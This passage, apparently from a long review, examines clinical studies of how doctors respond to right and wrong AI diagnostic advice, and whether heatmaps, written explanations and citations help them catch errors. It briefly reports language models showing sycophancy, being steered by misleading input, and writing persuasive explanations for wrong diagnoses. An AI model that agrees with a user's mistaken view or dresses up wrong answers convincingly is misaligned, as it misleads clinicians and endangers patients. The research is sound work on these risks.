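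Some of the 38 reversals would have happened without the AI. A pathologist who first estimates 27% may estimate 23% two weeks later, which counts as a reversal if the AI's estimate was also below 25%. Such small shifts can't explain most of the reversals, though, because the final estimates in these 38 cases were off by an average of 23.6 percentage points, about twice the average error across all estimates made with the AI.

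Participants still made smaller errors with the AI, averaging 12.0 points compared with about 14.4 on their own. But the AI pushed more estimates over the 25% line in the wrong direction than in the right one. Those crossings matter more than the average error if the laboratory only needs to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells to test.

Participants relied on the AI more under time pressure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but wrong advice overturned the same number of their correct estimates with and without time pressure (19 of 280 in each condition). Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these errors worse, since the final estimates were 27.8 points off with it and 19.4 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 estimates and they varied widely, and the researchers present it only as a description.

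More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under five years in the field to over 15, and reliance, scored from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each higher band. This agrees with the mammography results, but only two participants had less than five years' experience. Lower reliance also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because a pathologist who trusts herself will reject more bad advice and, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, more good advice.

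Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their estimates with the AI relied on it more. The second link may exist because people feel surer once they have adopted a machine's answer. Either way, a doctor's confidence after consulting an AI doesn't show that she has checked its answer.

### How much of this is confirmation?

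Of these experiments, only the pathology study is known to have recorded first judgments that can be matched to each final answer. The abstract of the 2025 trial and the registry entry for the nudge trial do not mention physicians having to commit to a diagnosis before opening the advice, and Dratsch's radiologists could see the suggestion while reading the images.

The AI in these experiments also did not respond to the clinicians' views. The nudge trial used recommendations written in advance and gave physicians no live chat with the model, which kept differences in prompting skill out of the results. This also meant that the advice could match a physician's wrong idea only by coincidence, so the sycophancy and content steering that Lopez and colleagues measured could not occur.

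Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 doctors read a vignette in which researchers have planted a wrong AI diagnosis. Without the AI, 60 of them would have reached the correct diagnosis, and 12 would at first have picked the same wrong one as the AI. Only these 12 can experience a false confirmation. If a quarter of them would have corrected themselves without the AI, its agreement leads to three fewer correct diagnoses. If the 60 doctors who were right gave up their diagnoses as often as the melanoma clinicians did, the wrong advice would lead to about 26 fewer.

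Researchers tend to plant plausible errors, so more than 12 doctors might share the planted diagnosis. Even if all 40 did, the AI's agreement would account for ten errors under the same assumption. Planted-error trials are therefore mainly evidence about deference. They give a rough estimate of how dangerous it is for an AI to wrongly contradict a doctor, but very little evidence about cases like the pneumonia example, where the AI confirmed what the doctor already believed.

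Confirmation may play a larger part when the AI marks nothing. Mammography systems mark suspicious areas, so a cancer that the system misses has no mark. To a reader who has glanced at the image and seen nothing alarming, the lack of a mark looks like agreement. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

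Unlike the 2025 trial in Pakistan, this study included a comparison without AI, so the 32-point drop can't be explained by the loss of correct AI advice. Eye-tracking data suggest a reason for the drop. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers fixed their eyes on these cases less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer, which is close to premature closure.

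The study was small, and its researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. The 32-point drop must come mostly from cancers that the readers found when they worked alone, so it too is largely a measure of deference. But because each reader interpreted the examinations both with and without the AI, the same recordings could show whether readers who missed a cancer on their own spent even less time looking for it when the AI also missed it.

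## Do explanations and citations help clinicians notice the error?

A warning can make a doctor doubt an AI's answer but gives her no way to check it, which explanations are supposed to do. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked medical AI developers to make their tools' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This can protect patients only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones and clinicians can spot the difference.

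### Heatmaps that pointed to the bones

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, December 2023). The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians separately judged how likely each of three diseases was to have caused the failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways).

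The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as the baseline. Six more included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and a ninth included the opinion of a fictional colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

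Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built biased models. They trained one to predict a patient's age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got a high pneumonia rating regardless of their condition. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that another model rated overweight patients as likely to have heart failure and that its heatmaps highlighted body fat.

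Models can pick up this kind of bias by accident. Jenna Wiens, another of the researchers, gave the example of hospital records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that being female lowers the risk of heart failure.

| AI prediction | Heatmap | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
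| None (baseline) | no | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | no | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model | yes | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | no | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model | yes | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

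The results for the standard model make the optimistic end of that range less convincing. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to catch the bias, the heatmaps should have helped far more with the biased model than with the standard one. They raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points with the biased model and 1.5 points with the standard one, which narrowed the gap between the two from 14.2 points to 13.5.

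A loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician over the nine assessments with the biased model. If the bias corrupted only one of the three ratings for each patient, accuracy on that rating fell by about 34 points. According to The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors, most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. So the extra mistakes were mainly accepting diseases that the patients didn't have.

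If the invented patient with heart failure were 86 instead of 76, the model would support her doctor's suspicion of pneumonia because of her age, and the only sign of the error would be a heatmap over her collarbones. The trial can't show how often the model reinforced a mistaken suspicion like this, because clinicians saw different patients with and without AI. A clinician who accepted a false pneumonia rating may already have suspected pneumonia.

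### Why the clue didn't help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the heatmaps to be an obvious clue. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. Instead, the heatmaps had "seemingly no effect".

One reason she offered in the Michigan report is that clinicians must understand what an explanation is communicating. A heatmap shows where the model found something, but not what it found or why that is evidence of pneumonia. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone may take it for a software quirk. Most participants had little experience that could have corrected this mistake. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds didn't know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and fewer than a third had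 used a decision support tool before.

Radiologists might do better than these participants, who were not radiologists, but the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, in which researchers altered the AI's results, offers little support for this. When the AI wrongly flagged a normal chest X-ray, radiologists made a false positive judgment 86.0% of the time if they saw only the result and 80.5% if they also saw a box around the supposed abnormality. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19), though with only eight such cases the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

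The heatmap trial was an online survey, so no real patient depended on the answers, and clinicians got no practice in recognising a bad heatmap. Such practice might help. But Jabbour and colleagues also chose the kind of error that a heatmap is best suited to reveal. If a model uses the correct part of the lung but draws the wrong conclusion, its heatmap looks fine. In the invented pneumonia case, the heatmap would cover the hazy patch at the base of the right lung, where the doctor was already looking.

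### Written explanations for patients and physicians

A written explanation can give reasons that a heatmap can't. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. Participants saw the prediction and a confidence level, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

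In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how that change depended on whether the AI was right.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
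|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation made both the gains and the losses larger, and the written explanation had the biggest effect on both. An explanation that helped people notice errors would have made the gains larger and the losses smaller. The loss was about one and a half times the gain in all four rows, so the explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging when to follow it.

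Average accuracy hides the harm an explanation does when the AI is wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. It therefore raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In this experiment the AI was right 83% of the time, and the written explanation had the highest average accuracy. A company that chose its display by testing average accuracy would probably choose the most persuasive one.

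The way the researchers produced the text helps explain its effect. They had GPT-4V explain predictions that a separate image classifier had already made. When the classifier labeled an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features and more often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A person without training cannot weigh such signs. The researchers also acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

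The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and entered up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, they put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by about 21 points. The bare prediction helped most and the written explanation least, though the difference between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.27). When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation.

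Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

The accuracy figures can't support that conclusion, because the physicians had very few correct diagnoses for the AI to overturn. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 photographs. If physicians were right 11.5% of the time on those, each had about 0.3 correct diagnoses to lose. In the other wrong-AI cases, the physician's initial diagnosis was already wrong, so switching to the AI's answer would not change her score. The lay participants started near 70%, so they had far more correct answers to lose.

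For a fairer comparison of physicians with less experienced people, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, those who got some photographs right when the AI was right and none when it was wrong, and found more of them among the students. But a participant who knows little about skin disease can fit that description without ever copying a wrong answer from the AI, so the measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge.

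The written explanations may also have made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, which did better on this measure than other kinds of explanation, including when the AI was wrong. A doctor who is rightly unsure may order another test even if she keeps her diagnosis. Among lay participants, however, written explanations of wrong predictions weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

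Xu's account of how experts use explanations also describes how a false confirmation could happen. If a physician reads an explanation to check a diagnosis she already has, and the AI has made the same mistake, the explanation will give reasons for the wrong diagnosis. Most of the physicians' first diagnoses in this study were wrong, so some physicians must have been in that position.

### Should accuracy studies count shared mistakes?

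The melanoma study cited in earlier sections, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), used explanations designed to match dermatologists' own, with recognised features located on the lesion. Clinicians trusted the AI more and felt more confident in their diagnoses with these explanations than with the prediction alone. Their accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

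A rise in trust without a clear rise in accuracy may not be good, because clinicians may also have trusted the wrong answers more. A follow-up study with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a small gain in accuracy. Among 76 dermatologists, accuracy averaged over melanomas and moles was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them did better and 20 did worse.

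Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler responded to the first study in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They argued that averages like these hide false confirmation, false conflict and true conflict errors, and that researchers should report these errors. They also claimed that the best clinicians became less accurate with the AI, while the weakest stopped making true conflict errors.

Wies, Hauser and Brinker, replying for the original team, reported that their eight-case breakdown confirmed the first claim but contradicted the second. The 15 best clinicians made 26 mistakes in 205 readings on their own and 38 with the AI and its explanations. The 20 weakest clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis in half of the 104 readings where the AI correctly disagreed, compared with 44.6% for all clinicians, so the weakest were no better at accepting correct advice.

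The first claim needs caution because part of the best clinicians' decline may have nothing to do with the AI, a possibility neither side raised. The researchers probably picked the best clinicians by their scores without AI. If so, some of them had probably been lucky and would have done worse the second time even without AI. For the same reason, some of the weakest would have improved.

Nobody in the exchange objected to counting false confirmation. An ordinary accuracy figure already includes those cases as errors, but Rosenbacke and his co-authors wanted them reported separately. This is easy when a study has recorded clinicians' first diagnoses. It is also useful for studying explanations, which might help when the AI contradicts a clinician but do nothing when it agrees with her mistake.

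The melanoma study could test whether explanations help, because the same clinicians judged the same lesions with bare predictions and with explanations. In the text of their reply, Wies and colleagues compare the two only for true conflicts. Clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis in 170 of 359 of these readings after a bare prediction and in 160 after an explanation, a small improvement. For false confirmations, the text gives only the result with explanations. To tell whether explanations helped there, one would also need the number of mistakes clinicians corrected after a bare prediction, which someone could calculate from the public data.

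### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Unlike the other explanations, a citation points to text written by someone else, which a doctor can read to decide whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches treatment guidelines and a dermatology textbook before it answers. If the first search doesn't find enough, it can search twice more with reworded queries. It then gives the ten best passages to a language model, Llama-4 Scout, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

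The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions from medical question sets, first alone. They then saw CORA's choice with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and kept or changed their answer. The researchers removed the names of the guidelines and textbook so that physicians would judge the text, not its source's reputation.

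Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They still did worse than CORA alone, which was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions by the study's counts.

The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so the gain can't be credited to the citations. Some of the gain could also have come from thinking again, but probably not much, because all 110 corrections came in cases where CORA gave the right answer.

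Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer. The first two rows of the table are their figures, and the third is calculated by subtraction from their other counts.

| Situation | What physicians did | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
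| Physician right, CORA wrong | kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Both wrong | changed to the right answer | 0 of 23 | 0 of 21 |

The second row shows the study's most alarming result. The abstract describes it as a fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8%, but the two percentages come from different decisions, and no physician's resistance fell. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. The physicians determined which column each decision belonged to through their ratings of the passages. A physician who had begun to doubt her answer may have read the passage more generously, so that being persuaded led to the rating rather than the reverse. Harder questions could also have produced both more doubt and more generous ratings. The physicians were told to rate the passages without regard to whether they thought the answer correct, but people find that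 difficult.

There were also only 23 decisions, so the share of physicians who kept their right answer could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. A few faulty exam questions would also affect the result. If an answer key was out of date and a guideline supported CORA, the study would count a physician's correct switch as an error.

A cited passage that seemed to support CORA's answer was only modest evidence that CORA was right, but physicians reacted to it strongly. In 219 decisions, the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. CORA was right in 84% of those where a passage seemed supportive (121 of 144) and in 67% of those where none did (50 of 75). Physicians gave up their own answer for CORA's right one, or gave up a right answer, in 75% of the decisions with apparent support and 25% of those without.

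In these exam questions, the physicians' biggest mistake was rejecting good answers that seemed unsupported. They rejected 33 of these, and lost 15 right answers when there was apparent support. A physician who followed CORA in all 219 disagreements would have been right 171 times, while the physicians were actually right 141 times. That doesn't make blind trust sensible in a clinic, where some errors are much worse than others and CORA might be less accurate. The study used only questions for which the search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set.

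The citations were a poor way to catch errors. In 23 of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician judged that a cited passage supported the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and that physicians didn't reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

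The third row is the most relevant to false confirmation, although in some of these 44 decisions the physician and CORA may have chosen different wrong answers. In 21 of them, the physician judged that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, so the citations had worked as intended by exposing its poor grounding. None of those physicians went on to find the right answer, because recognizing that a diagnosis is poorly supported doesn't bring the correct one to mind.

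Chanda and colleagues measure how often physicians accept correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice, but they don't report the decisions where physician and AI were wrong together, which both measures leave out. This omission is a little surprising, since Wies and Brinker, two of the three who wrote the 2024 reply, also worked on this study. Physicians and CORA were wrong together in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been independent. The melanoma readings showed a similar pattern.

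### Which explanations researchers have tested, and on which errors

The table lists the explanations that studies have examined with clinicians when the AI was wrong. The last column gives the number of cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first and the clinician ended up right.

| Explanation | Study | Why the AI was wrong | Shared errors that clinicians corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
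| Heatmap on an X-ray | Jabbour and colleagues | researchers built it to rely on age or weight | unknown |
| Box around a finding | *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* | researchers altered its results | unknown |
| Weight given to each fact | Rosenbacke's ear infection study | researchers set it to be wrong 40% of the time | 1 of 24 |
| Recognised features marked on a skin lesion | Wies and colleagues | its own mistakes | 19 of 150 |
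| Heatmap, similar images or written text | Xu and colleagues | its own mistakes | unknown |
| Cited passages | Chanda and colleagues | its own mistakes | 0 of 44 |

The evidence is fairly consistent that explanations and citations do not help clinicians recognize that advice is wrong when it contradicts them. Heatmaps did not help clinicians notice even that a model was relying on the wrong part of the body, written explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong predictions, and physicians often thought citations supported wrong answers. These studies used images, exam questions and prepared vignettes. None tested explanations in a conversation where the clinician had told a language model what she suspected.

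There is much less evidence about errors that the clinician and AI share. Clinicians corrected 20 of the 218 shared errors in the table, but only the ear infection study, which accounts for one of those 20 corrections, shows how many they had corrected before they saw the explanation.

Explanations probably help little in these cases, because they give reasons for an answer the doctor has already reached, and those reasons will usually be familiar. In the invented case, an assistant could support the pneumonia diagnosis by citing the fever, the crackles and the hazy patch, and link to a real guideline on antibiotics. Every statement and citation could be accurate, and the doctor could check them all without being reminded of the patient's swollen ankles.

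## Why has access to a strong model often improved diagnosis so little?

Access to a strong model hardly improved physicians' diagnoses in an early trial, although such a model's advice on a written case is usually right. Later researchers set out to explain this result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources.

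The physicians' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, its median was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The trial by Goh and colleagues does not settle whether access to a language model improves physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although they concluded that access alone will not improve it in practice. The true effect on the diagnostic reasoning score could plausibly be anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. Physicians with GPT-4 also had 1.9 times the odds of naming a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct (plausible range 0.9 to 4.0). If 70% of final diagnoses had been at least partly correct without GPT-4, that ratio would mean 82% with it. The result could be due to chance, but a benefit of that size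 would matter to patients.

### What the score rewards

The score covered physicians' reasoning as well as the accuracy of their diagnosis. For each case, they filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Goh and colleagues thought accuracy alone was too shallow a measure of reasoning, so they adapted the grid from structured reflection, an exercise that makes physicians weigh evidence against their own ideas.

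Each plausible diagnosis earned up to 1 point, with up to 2 more for the findings that supported it and up to 2 for the findings against it. The final diagnosis earned 2 points if it was the best answer and 1 if it was only plausible. The published scores are consistent with a maximum of 19 points per case, including 2 for the next steps. If so, 12 of the 19 points depended on the findings and only 2 on the final diagnosis.

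Suppose the doctor in the invented case fills in this grid. He lists pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot, gives the correct evidence for and against each, proposes sensible tests, and names pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis. If the graders accept pneumonia as plausible, he scores 18 out of 19, or 95%, which is above GPT-4's median even though his diagnosis is wrong.

A physician who accepted a false confirmation could lose just one point, and the scoring didn't penalise sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis. The trial was therefore a reasonable test of how thoroughly physicians set out the evidence, but a poor test of whether GPT-4 corrected their mistakes or reinforced them.

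### Larger gains in later trials

The same group found a clearer benefit in decisions about what to do next. In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases with no single right answer. One question was how to follow up a lung nodule found by chance on a scan, which depends partly on the patient's wishes and on whether she is likely to return. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%. The scores look low because the rubrics listed every answer that an expert panel considered reasonable, so nobody was expected to come close to 100%.

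GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the physicians who used it. Those physicians gained most on the diagnostic questions, where the difference was 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting GPT-4 may have made them pause and think.

Both trials compared separate groups of physicians. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether physicians would revise answers they had already recorded. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing tiredness and breathlessness after a morning walk, and saw a heart tracing. They answered four multiple-choice questions, and after each one they saw GPT-4's advice and could change their answer. The researchers had prepared the advice for the first two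 questions, and for the other two the physicians chatted with GPT-4 themselves.

The actor was a white man for half the physicians and a Black woman for the rest, because the researchers were also looking for bias. Scores rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. Much of the gain came from the opening question. Only 12% of physicians had initially chosen to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% had chosen a daily low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days.

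GPT-4's advice on that question was right when the researchers prepared it in 2023. When they repeated the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. If the trial had used one of those later replies, the advice would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had already made.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, and another trial suggests how much such a group might matter. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested RaDaR, a model they had trained on rare diseases. Physicians first diagnosed five real cases unaided, then again with either an internet search alone or an internet search and RaDaR. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 28.0% in the group with only the internet search, and from 13.3% to 49.4% in the group that also had RaDaR.

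RaDaR added about 21 points to what a second look with a search engine achieved. Eight of the 84 physicians dropped out, probably six from the RaDaR group and two from the other, and the analysis excluded them. Even if those six had got every case wrong and the other two every case right, the RaDaR group would still have led by about 11 points.

RaDaR also made physicians more confident in their wrong diagnoses. Physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each case, and Chen and colleagues report that 65.9% of wrong diagnoses in the RaDaR group were rated 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the other group. Total errors were less common with RaDaR (51% of cases, compared with 72% without it), but confident errors were more common, occurring in 60 of 180 cases (33%) compared with 39 of 200 (about 20%). Some of these physicians may have seen RaDaR agree with their own wrong diagnosis, and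 others may have adopted a wrong diagnosis that RaDaR suggested. The published results don't separate the two.

The table summarises these trials. The differences come from the researchers' own analyses, so they don't always equal the gap between the two preceding columns.

| What physicians did | Without the model | With the model | Difference, in points (95% confidence interval) | Model alone |
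|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning grid | 74% | 76% | +2 (−4 to 8) | 92% |
| Management decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | +6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) | 43.7% |
| Chest pain questions, white male actor | 47% | 65% | +18, before and after advice | not reported |
| Chest pain questions, Black female actor | 63% | 80% | +18, before and after advice | not reported |
| Rare diseases | 28.0% | 49.4% | +21.4 (11.2 to 31.7) | not reported |

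The most recent evidence on management comes from NOHARM, a test of medical safety. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it in *First, do NOHARM* from 100 questions that generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. In April 2026, they extended the work with a randomized study in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians used ordinary resources for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked, including commercial AI products, for the last two. Plans gained points for important actions and lost points for inappropriate ones, with the most weight on errors that could cause severe harm.

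Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. So newer models had not closed this gap, at least for management.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the cases and the study design, and there was a substantial risk that journals had published mainly favourable results. These averages are fair evidence that models tend to help, but they can't explain why physicians with a model often do worse than the model alone.

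### What it takes to beat the model

None of these trials found that physicians using a model did better than the same model alone. The comparison for rare diseases is only rough. RaDaR's five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 67% of records from the hospital that supplied the trial's cases, while physicians who used RaDaR were right 49% of the time.

Small gains are less surprising than they sound, because a physician can beat a strong adviser only if she is good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the earlier illustrative group of 10,000 patients, only the AI was right in 2,550 cases and only the doctor in 1,050. If the doctor sides with the AI in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, her accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%. If she can't tell good advice from bad at all, she always ends up between her unaided accuracy and the AI's.

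To match the AI, the doctor needs a net gain of 1,500 correct diagnoses. If she accepts 75% of its good corrections, she gains about 1,910, so she can lose about 410 of her own correct diagnoses and still match it. To stay within that limit, she has to reject at least 61% of its wrong advice. The melanoma clinicians accepted about 55% of good corrections. At that rate, the doctor would gain only about 1,410, so she couldn't match the AI even if she rejected all its wrong advice.

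A doctor using a model 15 points more accurate than she is would reach about 80% accuracy if she responded to correct and incorrect advice as the melanoma clinicians did. Rosenbacke's physicians changed their answers in about 30% of disagreements, whether or not the AI was right. At that rate, she would reach 74%, a gain of only 4 points, even if she read every answer.

### Good advice left unused

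Studies outside the reasoning-grid trials give strong evidence that clinicians leave good advice unused. In true conflicts, where correct advice contradicted a physician's wrong answer, physicians in Rosenbacke's study kept most of their wrong answers, and those who used CORA kept more than a third. Each wrong answer kept this way reduces the benefit of a good model.

Wu and colleagues similarly found in their chat transcripts that GPT-5.4 had often recommended appropriate actions that physicians left out of their plans. If the physicians had included everything it recommended, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant did in those chats. This suggests that the physicians and the assistant each identified appropriate actions that the other missed.

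But a physician who leaves out a recommendation hasn't necessarily rejected advice that contradicts her diagnosis. She might omit a blood test or a follow-up visit because she thinks it unnecessary, assumes it goes without saying, or is in a hurry. Only some of these reasons have anything to do with her working diagnosis. The claim that physicians should have included everything also depends on hindsight, since they didn't know which recommendations the specialists would approve.

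Some physicians didn't use the AI's advice. In the NOHARM study, 72 of the 101 physicians sent the supplied assistant at least one message, though some of the rest may have used a different AI product. Physicians who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't, but they may also have been more diligent or had easier cases. Non-use doesn't explain the result of the 2024 diagnostic trial, because all 22 physicians with a surviving transcript had used GPT-4.

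Physicians may also have good reasons to distrust a model. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians see these models, they are often sceptical because a model doesn't show how it obtained the evidence for its conclusion. In one of the study's examples, a model suggested a large infusion for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, which could have caused the same harm as the infusion in the invented case. A physician who has seen such an answer may reject a good one later.

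### Narrow and leading questions

Physicians can also fail to get the best answer from the model. When GPT-4 worked alone in the 2024 trial, it received the full text of each case, the questions in the grid, and a prompt the researchers had refined over several rounds. A busy physician may type a much shorter prompt.

In the chat logs from the chest pain study, many physicians pasted in the vignette or the question. One asked only about the best management for a patient with chest pain and two abnormal test results, leaving out the patient's age and history. Goh and colleagues sorted the messages into types but didn't report how common each type was.

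There is good evidence that leading questions would do harm if physicians asked them. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, misleading input steered GPT-4o, a close relative of the model in the early trials. But they didn't count how often clinicians volunteer a wrong diagnosis in an ordinary chat.

In the NOHARM study, physicians who used the assistant sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and the number of messages didn't predict their scores. This is some evidence against the idea that longer conversations would have helped, but it isn't strong, because physicians may send more messages about cases they find difficult, which would hide a benefit.

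One could measure how much poor questions reduce the model's usefulness by comparing the answer a physician received with the model's answer to the full case. If the two were equally good, the physician's question wasn't the problem. In Wu and colleagues' transcripts, physicians left out many good recommendations they had received, which suggests that their questions often weren't the problem.

### Practice with prompting

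Goh and colleagues thought the physicians in their study might have lacked skill in writing prompts, and suggested training them or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. Eight of the 50 had never used a chatbot of this kind, and another six had used one only once.

The study's data give this explanation slight support. Among physicians who used such tools more than once a month, GPT-4 raised scores by 5 points (−7 to 16). Among the rest, it lowered them by half a point (−8 to 7). The difference is in the expected direction, but the ranges overlap almost completely, and only nine of the physicians with access to GPT-4 used such tools that often.

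The management trial is evidence against the idea that physicians gained little because they lacked skill in prompting. Its physicians used the same model with only basic instructions on how to use it, and just under a quarter described themselves as frequent users. They still scored as high as GPT-4 did with a carefully developed prompt. Prompting may matter more for a diagnostic grid than for open questions about management, but a general lack of skill should have held physicians back in both trials.

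Qazi reported a 27.5-point gain for trained physicians, while the untrained physicians in the 2024 trial gained only 2 points. The two trials also differed in their cases, models and scoring, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to training.

Better prompts improve models' answers. In the NOHARM tests, general-purpose models scored higher when their instructions asked for complete recommendations, although the specialised medical tools scored lower. *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial by Everett and colleagues, started from the problem of weak prompting and gave physicians a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for collaboration. According to Bokov and colleagues, those physicians did better than others using conventional resources but didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. So removing the need to write good prompts seems to help physicians without giving them an advantage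 over the model.

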